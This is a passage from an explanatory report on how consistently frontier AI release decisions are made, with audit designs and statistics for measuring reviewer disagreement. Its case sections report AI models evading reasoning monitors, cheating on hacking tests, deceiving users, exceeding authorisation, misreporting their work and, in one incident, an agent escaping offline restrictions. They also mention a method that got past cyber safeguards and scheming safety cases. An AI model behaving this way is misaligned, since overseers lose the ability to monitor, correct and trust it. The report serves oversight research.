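The safeguards also differed. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Anthropic relied mainly on limiting who could use Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, it gave access to just over 40 organisations so they could use the model to find and fix flaws in their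 own code and in open-source software.

The two companies may not have made opposite decisions. OpenAI's public model was meant to refuse dangerous cyber requests, and only vetted defenders could use versions with fewer restrictions. The decisions differ if we code them by whether the public could use the model, since it could use GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. They match if we code them by whether the company meant to give the public its model's full hacking abilities, since neither did. Fischman points out that the way a researcher codes court decisions can change how much the results reveal. With only two decisions, the coding can determine the whole result.

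The companies also decided in different circumstances. Anthropic's Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that rivals would have similar models in 6 to 18 months. Withholding Mythos Preview would therefore give defenders a head start. Once a second company had a similar model, withholding that second model would have gained defenders less time. A reviewer who applied the same standard to both models might still have recommended different releases.

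### Two versions of Astra

Comparing two decisions by one company removes some of these differences. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, within a month.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, then judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests that used known tricks for getting past refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

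OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features.

Some of the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write before they act, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring it had become harder. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in other tests.

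OpenAI was less satisfied with GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond what users had authorised, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the developers wanted a model that wouldn't give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also be more likely to do things that nobody has authorised.

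By OpenAI's account, the two decisions are consistent because the first model met the bar and the second didn't. Outsiders can't check this, since OpenAI hasn't said where the bar is. AISI's later results also make the contrast less clear. Mint reports that in simulations, AISI found the released GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had been better than Sol at staying within its authorisation. Both findings could be right, because the tests differed, but a committee with AISI's results in its dossier might have been less confident about the first release.

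The standard for release may also have changed between the two decisions. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped most work with its most capable models until it had better precautions. The agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, but reviewers who had just dealt with that incident might have judged any model more strictly. The public record doesn't show whether they had rightly learned something about the risk, which would make the change an improvement, or were only shaken, which would make it occasion noise.

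### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and put off the general release of some advanced models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said the company might extend that delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

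News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. The summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing the model, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes a delay in training. Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* limits the pause to "some of their frontier models". A researcher who relied on news coverage could record the same announcement as a delayed release, a delayed training run, or both.

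### Why these decisions give no estimate of noise

Fischman's method works because a court could have given any case to any of several judges, but AI developers judge their own models. If one company released 90% of its models and another released 70%, the second might have built more dangerous ones, so the gap wouldn't show that the two would disagree about at least 20% of models. Auerbach and Sobel left out every case that no other judge could have received, and the same rule would exclude every case from a comparison of AI developers.

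Developers also know in advance who will judge the model, which affects what they submit for judgment. Auerbach and Sobel excluded people who applied for asylum only after the government had moved to deport them, because some of them may have known their judge when they decided whether to apply. A developer can likewise train a model until it expects its own committee to approve the release, or never propose a release. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version of Mythos Preview generally available, so it is debatable whether the company withheld a release.

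The small number of decisions is another obstacle. Suppose a committee has approved 9 of 10 models. If we treat those ten as a random sample, the committee's long-run approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Waiting for more decisions doesn't help much, because a committee that judged ten models over two years would have faced ten different sets of abilities and safeguards.

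The rules also change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own. OpenAI has since added safety requirements that could slow future releases, according to a spokesperson cited in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Two opposite decisions may therefore each have correctly applied the rules in force at the time.

Fischman's basic method also assumes that one judge's decision doesn't affect another's. But developers watch each other closely, and their policies allow them to take rivals' models into account. Governments may influence developers too. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios, the White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept access narrow for that reason, the decision would be weak evidence of how its own reviewers judged the risk.

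Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think the problems with new models can be fixed, while others want to stop training such models altogether, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Today. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Like Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, it shows that informed people disagree. But nobody asked these employees the same question about the same dossier, and those who talk to reporters may not be typical, so we can't calculate a rate of disagreement from their views.

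### What a public register would have to record

A public register could remove some of these obstacles if it contained more than a list of releases. The obstacles suggest what else to include.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every model that reaches a fixed stage of testing, entered before the decision | Shelved models would otherwise be missing |
| The exact version, with a dated copy of the dossier | People compared GPT-5.5 with two different versions of Mythos Preview |
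| Separate decisions on training, internal use, limited access and general release | News reports mixed these up in November 2026 |
| Which users get which abilities, and under what safeguards | "Released" covers very different kinds of access |
| The rules in force, and any requirement added since the last decision | A stricter rule can look like a stricter reviewer |
| Test conditions, number of attempts, and all results, including those of outside testers | Ten attempts can mislead, and testers may disagree |
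| Who judged the dossier, by code number, and who else could have | Researchers need to know which reviewers to compare |
| Each reviewer's estimate of the risk, the limit applied, and verdict, written before discussion | The company's final decision hides any split |
| Later changes to access or safeguards, and new evidence | Otherwise people may judge the decision by facts that came later |

Developers couldn't publish all of this, because a full dossier might explain how to get past a model's safeguards or include details useful for making a weapon. The public could see a summary in the register, and auditors who have agreed to secrecy could see the rest. According to Business Today, Amodei has proposed that the law require independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Such auditors and evaluators could check that the entries were complete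 and unchanged since the decision.

When a case enters the sample is especially important. Auerbach and Sobel selected cases by application date rather than decision date, because the cases that finish in a given period are an unrepresentative mix of old, difficult ones and new, easy ones. If developers registered models only when they announced a release, the register would omit models they delayed indefinitely. A model should therefore enter the register when a specified round of testing begins, even if the developer has no plans to release it.

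Still, a complete register wouldn't make decisions comparable if each developer kept judging only its own models. Fischman's method would become usable if a regulator or an industry body kept a pool of qualified reviewers and assigned one at random to each model. Even then, the method would need many cases. If one reviewer approved 18 of 20 models and another approved 14 of 20, a gap that large would appear by chance almost one time in four between reviewers with identical standards.

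The same 40 reviews would be more informative if both reviewers judged the same 20 dossiers, because the body could then count their disagreements directly. If they disagreed about 6 of the 20, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. This range is wide, but more double reviews would keep narrowing it. With one reviewer per model, the disagreement rate could still be anywhere from 20% to 40% even if the body knew both approval rates exactly.

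## How can a decision that happens only once be audited?

A court can compare its judges because it hears many cases, but a developer decides only once whether to release a particular model. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein deny that this makes the decision special, writing that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once" (quoted in Kaibalyapati Mishra's 2022 review of the book).

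Their argument is counterfactual. *Noise #2* (2024), a blog post about the book, explains it with decisions such as buying a company or picking a child for a sports team. If another manager or coach with a different background could have decided differently on the same facts, the decision was noisy even though it was made only once. The book summary on Readingraphics includes the corollary that noise exists even when nobody can detect or measure it.

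If one-off decisions are as noisy as repeated ones, methods that reduce noise in repeated decisions may also help with one-off decisions. This is an inference, and the evidence for the methods themselves is disputed. *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on a statistics blog, endorses Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations rest on "a selective and uncritical review of an often weak literature".

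A developer can measure how much reviewers differ over one dossier even when the model is the first of its kind, because this takes many reviewers but only one dossier. A new kind of model has no reference class, which is a group of similar cases that shows how often something happens. An underwriter has priced thousands of policies, but whoever reviews the first model that can carry out a long cyberattack unaided has never seen one like it. The lack of a reference class matters when the developer wants to predict how much reviewers will differ over the next model, which may be nothing like this one.

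The lack of a reference class may also cause disagreement. One reviewer might compare the new model with its predecessor, another with a skilled human hacker, and a third with older hacking tools that criminals took years to adopt. Each comparison is reasonable, but they can lead to very different estimates from the same evidence. One-off decisions could therefore be noisier than repeated ones. The counterfactual argument shows only that they can be noisy, so the amount of noise has to be measured.

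Auditors can create the missing comparisons in four ways.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A second panel judges the live dossier | Total spread on the decision at hand | Whether the spread is level, pattern or occasion noise |
| Reviewers judge past dossiers again | Each reviewer's strictness, and pattern noise | Whether the new model is comparable |
| Reviewers judge invented dossiers that differ in known facts | The weight each reviewer gives to each fact | Reactions to facts the auditors left out |
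| Auditors look for contradictions in one reviewer's answers | A minimum number of mistakes by that reviewer | Mistakes the reviewer makes consistently |

### A second panel for the live dossier

The most direct method is to give the dossier to more reviewers before the company decides, without telling them what the first panel concluded. They also shouldn't start with the developer's conclusion, which the developer's safety argument is written to support. Auditors can therefore give reviewers only the test results and the description of the safeguards at first, and ask each of them to estimate the risk. They then hand over the developer's argument and collect a second estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the argument influenced each reviewer.

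Auditors should collect individual judgments, because comparing two panels' verdicts on a one-time decision gives only one result. If separate panels disagreed a quarter of the time, roughly as the NeurIPS committees did, they would still agree three times out of four, so a single agreement is weak evidence of consistency.

With individual judgments on one dossier, auditors can calculate the total spread but can't divide it. In the earlier invented audit, reviewer D scored dossier X 15 points above the average. The full table showed that 10 of those points were general strictness and 5 were particular to X. With only dossier X, the auditors would have one equation:

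strictness + particular view of X + momentary deviation = 15

From one verdict, the auditors can't tell whether reviewer D is strict about everything, alarmed by this one model, or having a bad day. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because each new verdict has the same three possible explanations. To separate them, the auditors need the same reviewers to judge other dossiers, and to judge some of them twice.

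### What a few reviewers can show

A small panel may happen to contain people who think alike, or one person with extreme views. If judgments follow a normal distribution, auditors can work out how far the measured spread might be from the spread in the whole pool of possible reviewers. Let *s* be the standard deviation of *n* reviewers' judgments, calculated by dividing the squared deviations by *n* − 1, and let σ be the standard deviation in the pool. Then the quantity

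(n − 1) × s² / σ²

follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For five reviewers, it falls between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of samples. Rearranging gives a 95% interval for σ from *s* × √(4 / 11.14), or 0.60*s*, to *s* × √(4 / 0.484), or 2.87*s*.

| Reviewers | 95% interval, as a multiple of the measured value | If the measured value is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 6.0 to 28.7 |
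| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 6.9 to 18.3 |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.55 | 7.4 to 15.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 8.0 to 13.4 |

The intervals extend further above the measured spread than below it. With five reviewers, the true spread could be nearly three times the measured spread but is unlikely to be much less than 60% of it. Close agreement in a small panel is therefore weak evidence that the true spread is small.

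Estimates of small risks rarely follow a normal distribution, since one reviewer may say 1 in 50 and another 1 in 10,000, but their logarithms often come closer. On a base-10 scale, 1 in 1,000 becomes −3 and 1 in 100 becomes −2, so a standard deviation of 0.5 means that reviewers typically differ from the average by a factor of about three. If that figure came from sixteen reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the true factor would be 2.3 to 5.9. With five reviewers, it would be 2 to 27.

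Verdicts provide even less information. If 45% of the reviewer pool would vote to withhold a model, five randomly chosen reviewers would still all vote to release it one time in twenty. If four of sixteen reviewers vote to withhold, the share of the pool that would do so is probably between 7% and 52%, so two randomly chosen reviewers would probably disagree between about 13% and 50% of the time.

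These calculations assume that auditors choose reviewers at random and that the reviewers judge independently. Reviewers who share an employer may have the same training, read the same internal memos, and own shares in the same company. Auditors can still use them to find out whether other employees would have reached a different verdict, but they are a poor sample of competent people in general, because their common background may hide disagreement that outsiders would reveal.

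### Judging past dossiers again

Past dossiers provide the extra cases that a single decision lacks. If every reviewer judges the same four old dossiers as well as the live one, auditors can estimate each reviewer's strictness and subtract it from that reviewer's judgment of the new model. Suppose a reviewer's estimate for the live dossier is 0.6 above the panel's average on the logarithmic scale, or four times as high. If the reviewer also averaged 0.5 above the panel on the old dossiers, most of the difference is the reviewer's usual strictness. If the reviewer was usually close to the average, they have probably noticed something particular to the new model or misread something.

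This correction is rough. If pattern noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, it gives an average over four dossiers a standard deviation of 0.4 / √4, or 0.2, so when strictness appears to be 0.5, its true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

The auditors can also use the old dossiers to test the objection about reference classes. If reviewers differ about as much over the new model as they did over the old ones, the old dossiers are a reasonable guide to the noise in the new decision. If they differ much more, the developer shouldn't rely on its experience with earlier models. With sixteen reviewers and four old dossiers, the spread on the new dossier would have to be roughly one and a half times the spread on the old ones before the auditors could rule out chance.

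Reviewers may recognise an old model, however. Anyone in the field who reads that a model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack will think of Mythos Preview, even if the auditors rename it. Auditors can delete names and dates and round the figures, but changing the test results substantially would create a different dossier. A version that the developer tested but never released is a better choice because it has no public history. After the last judgment, auditors should ask reviewers which model they thought each dossier described and what they knew of its later history. They can then repeat the analysis without the judgments of reviewers who guessed correctly.

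Hindsight is harder to remove, because even a reviewer who can't identify a model can tell that it is two years old and knows that models of that period caused no catastrophe. This could lower every reviewer's estimate of the danger. If it lowers them all by the same amount, the spread stays the same, and auditors can still compare the new reviewers with one another. But they shouldn't treat a difference between the new verdict and the original one as noise, because the new reviewers know more and the company's rules may have changed. Auditors can also limit the effect of hindsight by asking reviewers whether the tests in the dossier support the developer's claim, since the model's later history bears less on that than on whether the model was dangerous.

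Kahneman makes a similar distinction in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. When a fingerprint analyst changes a conclusion after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests, Kahneman calls the change bias, not noise. News about what happened after a release could similarly bias someone reassessing the release decision.

### Invented dossiers

Past dossiers differ in many ways at once, so auditors can't use them to tell why two reviewers disagree. Auditors can find out by writing short dossiers that differ only in facts they choose, as researchers did when they had federal judges sentence sixteen imaginary offenders.

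Suppose the auditors vary three facts. With the model's help, either 6 or 12 of 20 novices finish a dangerous procedure. Testers need either 6 or 60 hours to get past the model's refusals. The developer proposes to give access to either the general public or only vetted customers. These facts combine into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 dossiers. To find the weight a reviewer gives to novice success, the auditors take the reviewer's average score for the four dossiers in which 12 novices succeed and subtract the average for the four in which 6 do. Both groups contain the same combinations of the other two facts, so the effects of those facts cancel out.

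Auditors can estimate a fact's effect on a reviewer's scores more precisely from all eight dossiers than from a single pair. If a reviewer's occasion noise is 6 points, the difference between two scores varies by 6 × √2, or 8.5 points, by chance alone. The difference between two averages of four scores varies by only 4.2 points. Auditors can also check whether a fact matters more in combination with certain others, for instance whether weak refusals worry a reviewer only when the public has access.

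Comparing reviewers' weights can show disagreement that comparing their averages would miss. One reviewer might add 25 points for weak refusals and 5 for novice success, while another adds 5 and 25. Both would have the same average over the eight dossiers and appear equally strict, but they would reach opposite verdicts on some models that do badly on one measure and well on the other.

Without planned cases, researchers need a great many decisions to learn this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers fitted small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and record. After they set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain, the trees reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. But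 the trees differed between magistrates. Similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% when different magistrates did.

The gap between those two percentages is more informative than either alone. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so two decisions picked at random would match about 71% of the time. Since 55% is well below that, the matched cases probably weren't typical. The gap still suggests that magistrates had stable habits their colleagues didn't share, which an audit with invented dossiers is meant to detect.

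The study also reveals a weakness of short invented dossiers. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions fit none of the good rules. Manchanda and colleagues checked the hearing records for a sample of these and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or details the magistrate mentioned that weren't in the database. If experts reviewing a model also respond to unusual details, auditors who reduce a dossier to three facts will remove some of what the experts are there to notice. Auditors also can't use invented dossiers to test how experts respond to a danger that the auditors haven't thought of.

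### Contradictions

An auditor can find some mistakes from one reviewer's answers alone, without knowing the right decision. Suppose two invented dossiers are identical except that 6 of 20 novices succeed in the first and 12 of 20 in the second. If the same limit on risk applies to both, a reviewer who withholds the first model and releases the second has made at least one mistake.

The two dossiers must be equal in every other respect. Better testing often uncovers more dangerous behaviour, so a reviewer may reasonably be more comfortable with a well-tested model whose dossier looks worse. A model that crosses a threshold may also get stronger safeguards, which can justify a more lenient verdict.

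Occasion noise will make even a careful reviewer contradict themselves sometimes. With occasion noise of 6 points, a reviewer who really considers the second model 5 points more dangerous will score it lower than the first 28% of the time. If the difference is 15 points, that happens only 4% of the time. Auditors should therefore use pairs with a large difference and count contradictions over many pairs.

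An auditor can also check whether a reviewer's probabilities are consistent with each other. A reviewer can't consistently put the chance of any severe harm at 3 in 1,000 and the chance of a severe cyberattack at 4 in 1,000, because the first includes the second. Similarly, if the conclusion of a safety argument fails when any one of several claims fails, reviewers shouldn't be more confident in the conclusion than in the claim they doubt most.

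A stronger check compares a reviewer's confidence in a whole argument with the product of their confidence in each part, but it can be unfair. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyber misuse. They found that a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A reviewer with 97% confidence in each part would be only 81% confident in the whole. These figures assume that the doubts are independent. If all seven parts would fail for the same reason, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, a reviewer can consistently be 97% confident in each part and in the whole. Auditors should ask about shared reasons for doubt before they call such an answer a contradiction.

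The same arithmetic can make reviewers seem to disagree more than they do on any one part. Two reviewers who differ by 2.3 percentage points on each part differ by 14 points on the whole, so auditors should ask about both the parts and the whole.

### What every reviewer must know

All these designs assume that reviewers are judging the same thing. A review of an argument that Google DeepMind published shows how easily that assumption can fail. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share). According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked those abilities.

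*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) assessed this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the assessment for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument in its decision about deploying the model or had meant it only as research. When team members separately wrote down what its purpose might be, they came up with at least fourteen possibilities, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

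DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the argument either. Elsewhere it had described such harm as significant for humanity and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues therefore defined it themselves as a single incident with more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion.

People who agree about what happened in an accident can still disagree about whether it refutes a safety assumption if they define severe harm differently. DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers replied with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike accident meets the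 reviewers' definition of severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss doesn't. On these figures, neither loss comes close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

The reviewers also had to guess what "internal deployment" meant. It could cover DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. They could not tell whether the argument applied only to the language model or included the tools, memory and monitoring around it. The reviewers' own description of the system listed eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the model.

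A common dossier should therefore specify:

- the decision, the options, and who would get access
- the exact version of the model, and its tools and safeguards
- the harm in question, with numbers and a time limit
- the limit on acceptable risk, and who set it
- how long the conclusion is supposed to hold, and what would end it
- what evidence the developer has withheld, and what part it plays in the argument

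Reviewers also need the same instructions. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find flaws. But that assignment will probably make a panel stricter than one that has to weigh both sides.

Their review began with six independent readings, but the team then divided the work and published one joint assessment without measuring how much the members had differed, so it wasn't a noise audit. It does show that first impressions are worth keeping, because the initial notes together contained many of the later findings and some significant points that the team never developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more problems immediately, so disagreement on a panel that mixes experts with beginners will partly reflect differences in skill.

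Reviewers can misunderstand even a complete dossier. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision makers show they can explain, question and revise the case for a decision, and predict how the system would behave. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone. An audit could use a simpler version by asking reviewers a few factual questions before their first estimate. If a reviewer thinks the public will get access but the proposal covers only vetted customers, the auditors can correct the mistake without discussing the verdict.

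### An audit plan for one developer

Suppose a developer expects to decide in three months whether to release a model with strong cyber abilities. The following plan uses all four designs. Its numbers are starting points, since no developer is known to have tested such a plan.

The developer recruits sixteen people with computer security experience whom it would trust with the real decision. Eight are employees who didn't work on the model and don't report to anyone who did. The other eight are outsiders whose contracts guarantee payment whatever they conclude. An outside auditor runs the study and keeps the list linking names to code numbers, so managers never learn how an individual employee voted.

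**Dossiers and repetitions.** Only the live dossier has to fit into the release schedule.

| When | What each reviewer judges | Time per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the live dossier is ready | Four past dossiers, including one for a model the company didn't release | 2 days |
| Before the decision | The live dossier | 1 day |
| After the decision | Eight short invented dossiers | Half a day |
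| Six weeks later | Four of the invented dossiers, reworded and in a new order | A quarter of a day |

The total is 60 working days, somewhat less than the four person-months that the DeepMind review took. The repeats are worthwhile because an expert's judgments of the same case can vary greatly. Kahneman and colleagues mention software developers who estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. Sixteen reviewers with four repeats each provide 64 pairs of judgments, enough to put the true occasion noise between about 0.85 and 1.2 times the measured value. The repeats cover only short dossiers, so occasion noise on a full dossier could differ.

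**Questions.** Each reviewer answers alone and in writing:

1. What is the chance that, within a year, this release leads to the harm defined in the dossier that wouldn't otherwise have happened?
2. How confident are you in each main claim about the model's abilities and safeguards?
3. Given the company's limit on risk, would you release the model in full, release it with restrictions, delay it, or withhold it?
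4. What evidence would change your verdict?
5. Which model do you think this is, and what do you know about its later history?

The last question applies only to past dossiers, and reviewers answer it after they have judged all four. For the live dossier, they answer the first question both before and after reading the developer's argument. Auditors should also ask how dangerous the live model is compared with each past model. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that such relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones.

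**Confidentiality.** A full dossier may contain methods for attacking computer systems or getting past the model's refusals. Reviewers can read it in a secure room, and the auditor can remove details that an attacker could use. All sixteen reviewers must see the same edited version, because otherwise a difference between employees and outsiders might come from the editing. Two or three reviewers with clearance can read the full version and judge again. If their estimates change substantially, the edited version isn't adequate. The company can publish the spread and the count of each verdict without publishing the evidence.

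**Analysis.** The auditor reports the live result first, because the company needs it before deciding. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. The sixteen estimates centre on 1 in 2,000, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and four of them are above the limit. If panels of four averaged their estimates on that scale, about one panel in nine would exceed the limit. But sixteen estimates are too few to determine the average of the whole pool precisely. It could plausibly be between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 1,100, which would put the share of panels exceeding the limit between about 1% and 45%. The company should publish that range along with the central figure.

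The auditor then uses the past dossiers to estimate strictness, the invented ones to estimate weights, and the repeats to estimate occasion noise. The eight invented dossiers contain twelve pairs that differ in only one fact, so each reviewer has twelve opportunities to contradict themselves. The auditor can also compare employees with outsiders, but with eight people in each group, their average estimates would have to differ by a factor of more than about 3.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference wouldn't show that working for the company has no effect.

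Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that nothing happens after a noise audit "unless there is a lot of energy behind this". Before the first judgment arrives, the chief executive should therefore sign a list stating which audit findings will trigger action.

- If three or more of the sixteen reviewers choose a stricter option than the company proposes, the company postpones the decision until it has investigated their reasons. If only 5% of the pool would choose a stricter option, this happens by chance about 4% of the time. If 25% would, it happens about 80% of the time.
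- If the whole 95% interval for the spread is above what leaders said they would accept, the company changes its procedure before the next release. Suppose they accepted a typical factor of two, which is 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. A measured spread of 0.5 from sixteen reviewers has an interval that starts at 0.37, so it counts. From five reviewers, the interval would start at 0.30, and the result would be inconclusive.
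- If a reviewer contradicts themselves on three or more of the twelve pairs, the auditor asks them to explain those answers and reports the live result with and without their judgment.

The response to the first trigger depends on why the reviewers disagree. If they read the proposal differently, the company corrects the dossier and asks all sixteen again, including those who favoured release. If they disagree about a fact, such as how long the refusals would hold up against a determined attacker, the company runs a test that could settle it. If some of them applied their own limit, the auditor asks them to judge again using the company's limit and separately reports their objection to that limit to the board.

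No result from the audit should trigger a release. Sixteen reviewers who agree may all have relied on the same faulty test, so the company still has to make the case that the model is safe enough.

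## What can stand in for outcomes that come late or never?

The audit plan above would show how much sixteen reviewers differ, but not how often they are right. Anthropologists, survey researchers and forecasters have faced the same problem and found ways to estimate accuracy, or at least reward it, without knowing the right answers. Each method replaces the missing outcome with an assumption, and some of the assumptions are doubtful for release decisions.

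### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose reviewers A, B and C each judge many dossiers and call each model safe or unsafe. Half of the models are unsafe. Each reviewer is as accurate on safe models as on unsafe ones, and their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to misjudge a dossier whether or not A did. The auditors don't know the right answers, but they can count how often each pair agrees: 74% for A and B, 70% for A and C, and 65% for B and C.

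Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The equation becomes simpler if we replace accuracy with competence, defined as 2 × accuracy − 1. Competence is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Then:

2 × agreement − 1 = first reviewer's competence × second reviewer's competence

The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, which is A's competence squared. A's competence is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. B's competence is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so their accuracies are 80% and 75%.

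But the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%. Three reviewers who are usually wrong would then agree exactly as often as three who are usually right. Approval rates can't distinguish these cases, because each reviewer approves half of the models in both. The auditors therefore have to assume that most reviewers do better than chance. They also need at least three reviewers, because two give only one agreement rate, and a rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

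In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) derived the competence equation for researchers who question members of a culture without knowing the right answers. In their model, competence is the chance that a person knows the answer instead of guessing. In a test on simulated data with ten people and 50 questions, the average estimates were within 0.02 of the true competences and almost as precise as estimates made with the answer key. They also describe a test from *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), in which 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The researchers had the answer key and confirmed that the method reconstructed it accurately.

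Auditors who know how accurate each reviewer is can also weight the verdicts. Suppose A calls a model safe while B and C call it unsafe. A is right nine times for every error, B four times and C three times. The odds that the model is unsafe are then 4 × 3 = 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. If A were 95% accurate, the odds would instead be 19 to 12 that the model is safe. Batchelder and Romney calculate that settling 95% of questions with 99% confidence takes 23 people if their average accuracy is 75%, but only nine if it is 85%.

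Reviewers may be better at recognising safe AI models than dangerous ones, and the Dawid–Skene model allows for this. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It gives each reviewer a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each verdict when an AI model is actually safe and when it is actually unsafe. A computer can start by treating the majority verdicts as correct and calculating each reviewer's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each AI model is unsafe, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. They can still settle on the mirror-image solution, with safe and unsafe swapped. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts from the assumption that most people label consistently, which makes the sensible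 solution more likely.

The method can work well on real data. *BayesPath* (2026) used a version of it to estimate the mistakes of an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. A comparison with the true labels showed that the method had found the system's main mistakes, such as classifying heart tissue as muscle.

Such a system can label many slides, but release reviewers have few dossiers to judge. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that such estimates approach the true accuracies as cases accumulate, if errors are independent. In the three-reviewer example, the estimate of A's accuracy would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 100 dossiers and about 14 with 20. An estimate of 90% from 20 dossiers would hardly distinguish an excellent reviewer from a mediocre one.

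### A blind spot that everyone shares

The assumption of independence is the more serious difficulty. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, calls it the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Reviewers who rely on the same test results will often violate it.

Suppose the tests miss one kind of danger, which is present in 10% of the models, and all three reviewers call these models safe. On the other 90%, the reviewers are as accurate as before and their errors are independent. Their true accuracies fall by a tenth, but their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 73% and 68.5%, because they always agree about the models they all misjudge.

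| Reviewer | Accuracy without the blind spot | True accuracy with it | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 91% |
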